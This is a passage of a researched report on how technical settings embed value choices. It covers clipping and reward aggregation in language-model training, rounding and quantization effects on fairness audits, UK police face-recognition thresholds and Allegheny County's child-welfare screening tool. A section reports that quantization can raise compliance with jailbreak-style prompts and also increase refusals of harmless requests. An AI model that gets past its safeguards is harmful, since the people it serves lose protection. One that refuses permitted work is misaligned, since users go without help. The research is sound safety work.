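GRPO and PPO also use clipping to limit how far a single update can go. For each token, they stop rewarding further increases in its probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a limit, typically 1.2. A token can then rise from 50% to about 60%, or from 1% to about 1.2%, before it reaches the limit. Behaviors that are already common in the model's outputs can therefore grow much faster, in absolute terms, than rare ones.

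In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this asymmetry to explain why a math model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved when they trained it with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. They argued that clipping amplified a useful habit the model already had, reasoning in the style of computer code. If they are right, a numerical safeguard caused most of the improvement that people had credited to the reward.

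Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by training the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. The model often improved without clipping, and its performance could decline when clipping was used. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at most about a seventeenth the size of the remaining contribution. They think random rewards can help any model already strong on the training problems. In one run without clipping, a version of Llama improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although its training collapsed about 50 steps later.

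*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, adds a third possibility, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. According to the review, the question is still open.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the accuracies reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardized figures. The prompt template alone can lower a score considerably. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the same Qwen model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. Training that only improved the model's handling of the template could therefore look like a gain of about 18 points.

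The evidence that clipping affects variety is better. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the upper and lower clipping limits separately, and finds that the upper one reduces variety and the lower one increases it. *Learning on the Job* (2025) raised the upper limit from the default of 1.2 to 1.28 while training a model on programming problems. The change stopped the loss of variety and greatly improved test accuracy.

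These experiments used math and programming, where variety is useful mainly because it helps a model find correct answers. On questions where people reasonably disagree, losing variety could remove some people's views from the answers. None of these studies tested that, but theoretical results exist for a closely related setting.

### Whose preferences count

A program can check whether the answer to a math problem is correct. For most other requests, developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model usually gives each answer a single score, much as the kidney-exchange survey did for each patient profile.

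A single score has to merge the preferences of people who disagree. In the 2023 paper *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the standard method does this with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose people compare three styles of answer, and each pair of styles comes up equally often:

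- 60% of them like brief answers best, then detailed ones, then chatty ones.
- 40% like detailed answers best, then chatty ones, then brief ones.

Brief answers win 60% of their comparisons, whether they are compared with detailed or chatty ones. Detailed answers win 40% of their comparisons with brief ones and all of their comparisons with chatty ones, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores detailed answers highest, although most people prefer brief ones.

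This result is defensible because detailed answers are nobody's last choice, while brief ones are the last choice of 40%. But it depends on including chatty answers, which nobody likes best. If the developer leaves them out of the comparisons, brief answers win. Choosing which answers to compare can therefore decide which group's preference wins, even though it looks like routine data collection. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models should estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where people disagree.

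A second result concerns what happens after the reward model is finished. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that this keeps the model close to the kind of answers for which the reward model is accurate. The size of the penalty is a hyperparameter, β. If training works perfectly, the final probability of an answer y with reward r(y) is proportional to

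(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that this formula can nearly erase minority preferences, an effect they call preference collapse. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 60% of people prefer A to B. The standard reward model gives A a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The final model then gives answer A this often:

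| How often the starting model gives A | Final share with β = 1 | Final share with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

Only one of the six results matches the 60% share of people who prefer A. A small β turns a modest majority into a nearly unanimous one, while a large β makes the result mostly reflect the starting model's tendencies, even when most people disagree with them. In the bottom row, both effects work against the minority who prefer B.

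Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. In their experiments on two language models, this improved the match by 29% to 41% on their measure. Matching isn't always desirable. If 60% of people prefer the correct dose of a medicine and 40% prefer a wrong one, the model should give the correct dose every time. A 60–40 split seems much more reasonable for a question about the best style for a eulogy, but the same β applies to both questions.

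## Experiments on floating-point precision and quantization

Many experiments show that the choice of number format changes a model's outputs. Far fewer show that it changes who benefits or which value prevails, and those used public test data. None documents a deployed system in which a change of precision altered decisions about real people.

### How rounding changes an answer

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1000 and 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. So (1000 + 4) + 4 differs from 1000 + (4 + 4). Two scholarship students with the same part-marks could therefore get different totals if their marks were added in different orders. A large language model does billions of additions for every word it writes.

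Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in a batch because it is faster. The software may split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that your answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, which counts against the common explanation that answers vary because parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Switching to a different chip, or a different number of chips, can also change the order of addition.

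At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so a tiny rounding difference can change its choice when two words are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word in the second run and predicted all later words from a different text.

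### Repeating a question at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models.

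Yuan and colleagues measured how much the test scores of four models vary across 12 set-ups, which combined two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. They ran the models at temperature zero and compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with the 32-bit format FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
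| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is almost three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. The first two models reason at length before answering, so small differences have more chances to change a word. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing a model in 16 bits but doing the calculations in 32, which saves memory and removes most of the variation.

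*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how batching can still change a model's choice between nearly tied words, even at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that word probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 vary most across chips and batch sizes, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly change. *Instability Floors* (2026) tries to separate bias from noise in audits of medical AI. At temperature zero, the noise fell to zero for three of four models the researchers ran themselves, but not for a model they accessed through an outside company. An auditor who asks such a service the same question about a male and a female patient may therefore get different answers even if the model ignores sex.

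### When rounding changes a decision about a person

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, come closest to measuring who gains or loses. They kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed the arithmetic used to predict income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission from public records. A 4-billion-parameter language model made 204,204 of these decisions.

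Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the decisions. TF32, a faster format that some popular software uses by default on recent Nvidia chips, changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips, so the chip partly determined who got a different result. All the changed decisions were close to the threshold, and none of the study's main fairness tests came out differently.

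Rounding errors don't always cancel out. On an Apple chip, one program's default arithmetic changed 31 of a small neural network's employment predictions, all from "not employed" to "employed". Among the 71 people whose scores were closest below the threshold, the prediction changed for 27 of 38 men but only 4 of 33 women. Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration of the mechanism, not as evidence of discrimination, which seems right given that only 31 of 75,763 predictions changed.

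The 8-bit format FP8, which also rounds the model's stored numbers, had much larger effects. With FP8, a language model with 24 billion parameters classified 54% of 20,000 people as employed, compared with 45% in the 32-bit version, a difference of about 1,900 people. The gap between the rates for men and women fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, so the FP8 version passed a test with a 5-point limit that the 32-bit version failed.

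FP8 mainly made the model select more people. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that both versions selected the same number, the FP8 version also failed the audit, with a gap of 5.4 points. They conclude that an audit's result can depend on the format, but not that FP8 is fairer. No format changed the result under the American four-fifths rule, which treats an employer's selection rate for a group as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

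Still, if a "yes" led to a benefit, 1,900 more people would receive it because someone wanted to reduce server costs. The setting would then pass the difference test for being value-laden, even if the gap between men and women stayed the same.

### Quantization and social bias

Some quantization methods go further than FP8 and store each of a model's numbers in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. This shrinks a model to about a quarter of its 16-bit size, so it can run on a laptop or phone. In 2020, Sara Hooker and co-authors found that compressing image classifiers could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while reducing accuracy on underrepresented groups.

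*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. On one set, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average bias score showed no significant change. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit ones.

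The averages also hid differences between groups. One benchmark uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, so any definite answer relies on a stereotype. Across all the quantized models, biased answers became 1.1% less common for short people and 1.6% more common for men. But in the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, they became 10.3% less common for short people and 7% more common for men. The largest increase in any single version was 18.6%, for men in a much smaller Qwen model. The pattern varied from model to model, so quantization doesn't reliably harm any one group.

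Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found somewhat more consistent effects in four models. Stronger quantization tended to make generated answers slightly more stereotyped and less fair, but also less toxic. Most gaps between groups changed little, but on one benchmark stereotyping increased more for religion, and in some models for gender, than for other categories.

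A general ability test wouldn't necessarily reveal such changes. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.8% on a broad knowledge test, up from 63.1% for the original, while its stereotype score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 (0 means no bias). The choice of bias measure also matters. Scores on some measures based on sentence probabilities seemed to improve, but Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less sure about all the sentences, stereotyped or not.

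### Quantization and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A setting that changes how often the models refuse can shift the balance between caution and helpfulness without anyone deciding to do so.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization shifted the safety behaviour of two models in opposite directions. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts designed to get around its safety training, and a 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. This was not clearly an improvement, because the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, about 15% instead of 9.5%, though this second comparison was exploratory and so is weaker evidence. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B was less cautious than the original in a test that pushes models toward complying.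 Its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an AI judge, and Kaya's own labels suggested a larger increase. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did the 8-bit versions.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors shifted the models in both directions, averaging close to zero. Reversing every rounding error appeared to reverse the shifts, although neither reversed effect was statistically significant on its own. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Halving Llama's rounding errors left its predictions of ordinary text almost as good as the original's, but its rate of compliance with the prompts was still 5.8 percentage points lower. A developer who checked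 only prediction quality would probably miss the drop in compliance.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, measures of text quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that choose how to round by running the model on sample text. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, the quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68.

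The two studies got different results even for the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by over 20 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and slightly more caution with GPTQ. They used different prompts and different quantized copies, and Kaya's results suggest that either could matter. Both studied small models (at most 7 billion parameters) and relied mainly on AI judges, so the size of the effect in larger commercial models is unclear. Still, there is good reason to test each quantized copy separately.

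A stable refusal rate can hide changes in which requests a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized the temporary memory in which a model keeps track of a conversation. Mistral-7B refused 114 of 320 harmful requests before quantization and 107 with 4 bits. But it complied with 23 requests that it had previously refused, and refused 16 that it had previously accepted. With 2 bits, one model's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

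### Which languages lose most

In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits. Their text prediction deteriorated two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the lost prediction quality for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but they recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test.

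In contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The quantization method uses sample text to decide which of the model's numbers need the most precision. Using samples in other languages instead of English didn't significantly improve performance in those languages. The results most likely differ because small models at 3 bits have less precision to spare, but nobody has tested both models with both methods.

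Test scores may also miss a loss of fluency. The Llama study notes that Marchisio and co-authors hired human evaluators in 2024 and found that quantized models' writing became noticeably less natural in other languages than in English. Bangla has over 200 million speakers, but *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found no earlier work on how quantization affects the language's distinctive features, such as its complex word forms.

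### Two 16-bit formats in training

Precision also affects reinforcement learning. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 can store much larger and smaller numbers, while FP16 stores more digits. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Developers mostly use BF16 because very small gradients can round to zero in FP16 unless the software rescales them.

Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's answers and another to calculate how to update the model. Both use the same parameters but round differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same answer. The update is then calculated for a slightly different model from the one that generated the answer, and the differences add up over long answers.

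Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, using 1,460 math problems that a small model could already solve some of the time. A standard version of GRPO with BF16 reached 73% accuracy on these problems in one software library and 84% in another before its performance collapsed. With FP16, training was stable and accuracy reached about 99%. The best stable method with BF16 reached 95% on these problems and 34% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39% on the AIME for FP16.

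The format mattered much less once a model had been trained. A finished model scored 29.9% on the AIME in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16, so a developer who compared the formats only on finished models would have seen little reason to switch. Thinking Machines Lab found further evidence that the mismatch causes the instability. Training ran smoothly without the usual corrections when its two programs produced exactly the same numbers.

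Neither study measured effects on social groups or on competing values. The choice between the formats also fails the cost test in these experiments, because BF16 was worse by the developer's own measure. If a format made training collapse, the failure would be expensive, but it would be noticed.

### When rounding breaks a privacy guarantee

A proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers in a computer. The best-known example concerns the random noise in differential privacy. In 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that a standard way of generating this noise could reveal the information it was supposed to hide.

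Suppose an agency wants to publish how many people in a village have a rare disease, and the true number is either 0 or 1. It adds noise so that readers can't tell which. In theory the noise can be any real number, so every published result is possible in both cases. But if the agency's computer rounds the noise to multiples of 0.3, a true number of 0 can produce 0.6 or 0.9 but never 0.7. A true number of 1 can produce 0.7, because 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Anyone who sees 0.7 and knows about the rounding can then tell that somebody in the village has the disease.

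Real formats have much smaller gaps, but the gaps can still reveal the true number. If a result is possible with one record and impossible with another, no value of the privacy parameter ε correctly describes the protection, however carefully the agency chose ε.

Mironov's solution limits the range of the result and rounds it to a coarser grid after adding the noise, so that either true number can lead to the same published results. Later methods avoid the problem by generating whole-number noise with exact arithmetic. If the village's published number is 3, the true number could be 0 with noise of 3 or 1 with noise of 2. These fixes make the proof apply to the calculation the computer performs. An auditor checking a privacy guarantee therefore needs to see how the software generates its noise as well as the value of ε.

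## Laboratory tests of police facial recognition at different thresholds

The experiments described so far mostly used research models and public test data. British police use a face recognition program that a national laboratory has tested at several thresholds, and internal documents show what happened when police chiefs raised the threshold.

### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take when they detain someone. In a retrospective search, officers have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and want to know whether that person is in the database. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings. (The Home Office is the UK's interior ministry.)

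The software scores each custody photo for its similarity to the picture and returns the highest-scoring photos as candidates. One setting limits the number of candidates, and the other, the match threshold, removes any that score below it. Suppose the limit is five and the best five scores are 0.91, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71. With no threshold, the operator sees five faces. A threshold of 0.8 leaves two, and 0.95 leaves none.

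If the wanted person isn't in the database, a search without a threshold always returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong.

A trained operator compares the candidates with the picture by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who has to look for other evidence. The Home Office stresses that a match is intelligence, not proof, and that the algorithm makes no decisions.

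### The October 2025 test

The main evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test that the Home Office commissioned. It used photos of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory added these to about 180,000 real custody photos from London, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

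It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photo in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for volunteers in the database that returned the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for volunteers not in the database that returned anyone.

With no threshold, the right photo came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

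| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

(The last four columns give false positive rates.)

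Changing the threshold changes both the kind of error the software makes and which group it affects most. At a threshold of 0.8, the software almost never missed anyone in any group, and its errors were false candidates. Black women had by far the highest rate of false candidates, while the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. At 0.9, the false candidates disappeared, and the errors were missed matches. The software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. It missed Black men most often, in 17% of searches, although the difference between Black men and Black women was just short of statistical significance.

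The two errors also harm different people. A false candidate is someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture, and usually belongs to the same demographic group. That person could become a suspect. A missed match benefits a guilty suspect and harms the victim. When police are searching for a missing person or trying to identify a body, a missed match leaves a family without an answer.

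A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photos. Compared with 0.8, it loses 1.6 percentage points of true matches and removes more than 90% of the false positives, and the remaining differences in false positives between groups are not statistically significant. But someone could reasonably prefer 0.8, because an operator can reject a false candidate but can't recover a match the software never returned.

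### Ratios and numbers of people

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. This matches the rates at a threshold of 0.8, which were 9.9% and 0.1%. But White women accounted for roughly 800 of the searches, so their rate reflects about one false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it comes from 60 women, and the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

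The ratio falls at lower thresholds, to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.7, but the gap between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. The highest ratio therefore comes from the setting that produces the fewest false candidates of the three.

A threshold can also reduce false matches for every group and still widen the gap between groups. The laboratory looked at the top candidate in searches for people who weren't in the database, assuming equal numbers of searches for each group. With no threshold, 20 of every 100 searches put a Black woman first and 13 put a White man first. At a threshold of 0.7, about 13 put a Black woman first and one or two put a White man first.

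Real searches don't cover the groups equally. If police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, Black women would account for about 1% of searches but 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men would account for 7% of searches and 27% of the false top candidates. White men would account for 69% of searches and 29% of the false top candidates, still the largest share of any group. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm's bias does.

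### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office had some warning before this test. According to Wilding and Boffey, its own tests in 2022, after an upgrade to the algorithm, found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. The documents acknowledge that the change greatly reduced the bias, but call its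 results "of limited benefit".

The fall from 56% to 14% includes both the right people whom police no longer found and the wrong people whom the software no longer suggested, and the published figures don't separate them. If most of the lost candidates were wrong, the police gave up little by using the higher threshold, but if most were right, they had a serious argument for returning to the lower one.

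The laboratory's figures aren't enough to answer this. If real searches behaved like the laboratory's, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would have reduced the share of searches with a candidate from 56% to about 51%. Even raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would have reduced the share only to about 32%. (At 0.7, a share of 56% implies that about 35% of the people searched for were in the database, and a threshold of 0.9 would find 91.9% of those.) Either the original threshold was below 0.7, or real searches differ a lot from the laboratory's. Poor photos are a likely reason for such a difference, since a blurred picture of the right person may score well below 0.9.

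In the scholarship example, it was unclear whether anyone had thought about the setting. Here, the documents show that officials knew what the threshold did, weighed the bias against the loss of leads, and chose to keep the leads. The setting was therefore an undisclosed trade-off. It passes the record test inside the police, but the public could not see the record for more than a year.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that enforces data protection law, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

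The Home Office replied that it had acted on the findings by buying a new algorithm, and that trained officers review every result. Police forces reissued their guidance on checking matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition in London, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That would follow if most of the lost leads were correct, but the figure for how many were correct is missing.

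### What the undisclosed setting leaves unknown

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office disclosed that, at the operational setting, the system returned the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's table, this true positive rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

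The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and 71.6% at 0.7. The Home Office says that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". That description seems more accurate at 0.8 than at 0.7, where half of the searches for Black people who weren't in the database returned someone. If the threshold in use were published, readers would know which row of the table applies.

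Even then, the table wouldn't predict how many people the police wrongly suspect. The real database has about 100 times as many photos as the test database, which makes false matches more likely, and it has a different mix of people. The test photos were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often have poor ones. BBC News' *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reported that only 2% of Police Scotland's searches found a potential match. The laboratory also didn't test the human reviewers, so the share of false candidates they reject is unknown.

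Records of harm are also limited. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches to the police chiefs' council, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a wrong match. Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, says retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

A laboratory test at several settings is still very useful. Only the threshold differs between the rows, so the test shows that moving it can change who bears the errors, and it shows roughly what police give up by doing so. A test at a single setting would have missed this, because the software would have appeared to produce no false positives at 0.9 and to find everyone equally well at 0.8.

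### The replacement and the inspection

The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from IDEMIA in a new national face matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it at the Home Office's request. The Home Office expected the replacement to become operational in 2026. It says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That is encouraging, but it depends on which setting is used. The old algorithm also had a setting with no false positives for any group, and the police stopped using the higher threshold they had tried because it gave them too few leads.

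The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In the House of Lords, the minister Lord Hanson linked the request to the concerns of communities that feel overpoliced (Parallel Parliament, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2025). Earlier that year, the inspectorate had itself called on forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025).

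*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's findings, which came out in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied too heavily on a match without enough checks, and forces didn't always record their searches.

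These findings weaken the Home Office's main reply, because human review protects people only if officers do it properly. Missing records also make it harder to find out how often wrong matches led to investigations. The 74% figure is higher than the 56% from before the 2024 change, but the two may not cover the same searches, so they don't show that the threshold has fallen.

Earlier that month, the government had promised a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

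### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition cameras scan people as they pass and compare each face with a watchlist. A false alert harms the passer-by directly. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says police in London detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him.

Police are more open about the thresholds they use for live facial recognition. The laboratory recommends 0.64. In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, says it has used 0.64 since July 2024 and never less than 0.6. South Wales Police also uses 0.64. A government release, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists the threshold, watchlist size and number of faces seen for each deployment at the port of Holyhead.

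A live threshold of 0.64 isn't necessarily looser than a retrospective one of 0.8, because each algorithm has its own scale. The laboratory warns against comparing thresholds between algorithms. The watchlists (1,942 and 4,867 entries at Holyhead) are also far smaller than the national database, and this reduces false matches.

POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts but only 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which implies over three million faces. The second percentage sounds far more impressive, though both describe the same ten mistakes. POST gives the threshold as 0.6, but the force says it was 0.64 from July 2024, so the stricter setting probably applied for at least part of the year.

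These results look much better than those for retrospective searches, but they cover only false matches. When a wanted person walks past and the software doesn't flag them, nobody records the error. Measuring missed matches requires a test with people whose identities the testers already know, as in the laboratory.

Good results in one police force don't guarantee good results in another, either. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding potential accuracy and bias risks. Forces can also lower the threshold without asking a judge, as the MP Dawn Butler pointed out in 2024.

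### Amazon's 80% default

In a disputed 2018 test, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It kept the default similarity threshold of 80%, which Amazon considered unsuitable for police use. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Of these, 11 (39%) were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

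Amazon objected that a threshold of 80% was fine for recognizing everyday objects but too low for police work, for which it recommended 99%. It said it had repeated the comparison at 99% with a much larger set of photos and found no false matches. Amazon was right that the threshold mattered, but the ACLU had used the product's default settings, and a police force that didn't know about the recommendation could have done the same.

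The dispute was about false matches, so it didn't establish how many true matches police would lose at a 99% threshold. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer for Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

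## Audits of deployed systems from their code, weights and records

The National Physical Laboratory could test the police's software by feeding it photos. Outsiders can't do the same with a system that scores families from confidential government records. They need the records, the model's weights, the source code or leaked documents, and what they can learn depends on which they get.

### How Allegheny County scores a family

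Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. The tool combines county records on everyone named in the report, such as earlier reports, jail time, juvenile probation and use of mental health services. It predicts how likely a court is to remove a child from the home within two years. State law requires the county to investigate abuse and severe neglect, so the tool is not used in those cases.

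Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe how version 2 turns predictions into recommendations:

1. The model gives each child a probability of removal.
2. The software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the child records used to develop the model, so a score of 20 means that the probability is in the top 5%.
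3. The household takes the score of its highest-scoring child.
4. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor can override the default but has to give a written reason.

The third step enlarges the high-risk group. The scale is designed so that about 15% of child records score 18 or more, but 24% of referrals (reports to the county) fell into the high-risk category. If each child had an independent 15% chance of such a score, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower because siblings share much of their family history, but extra children still give a household more chances to reach 18.

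The 2019 report also gives two versions of the age rule. Its definition covers a child aged 16 or younger, while the message on the screener's display reads "under age 16". A household whose only child is 16 and scores 18 is high risk under the first version but not under the second.

The county has changed other cutoffs openly. A low-risk rule, which makes no investigation the default, originally applied only to households with a score below 11 and no child under 12. By 2024, it covered scores up to 12 if every child was at least seven, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A family with a score of 12 whose youngest child was eight therefore went from no recommendation to a default of no investigation.

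### One family, four displays

In 2023, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* presented an audit of the tool. The county had supplied referral records from 2010 to 2014 with names removed, the weights of several versions, and three months of live data from 2021. This unusually good access let the auditors recalculate scores, combine them differently, and retrain the model without certain kinds of records. They mostly studied the version in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1.

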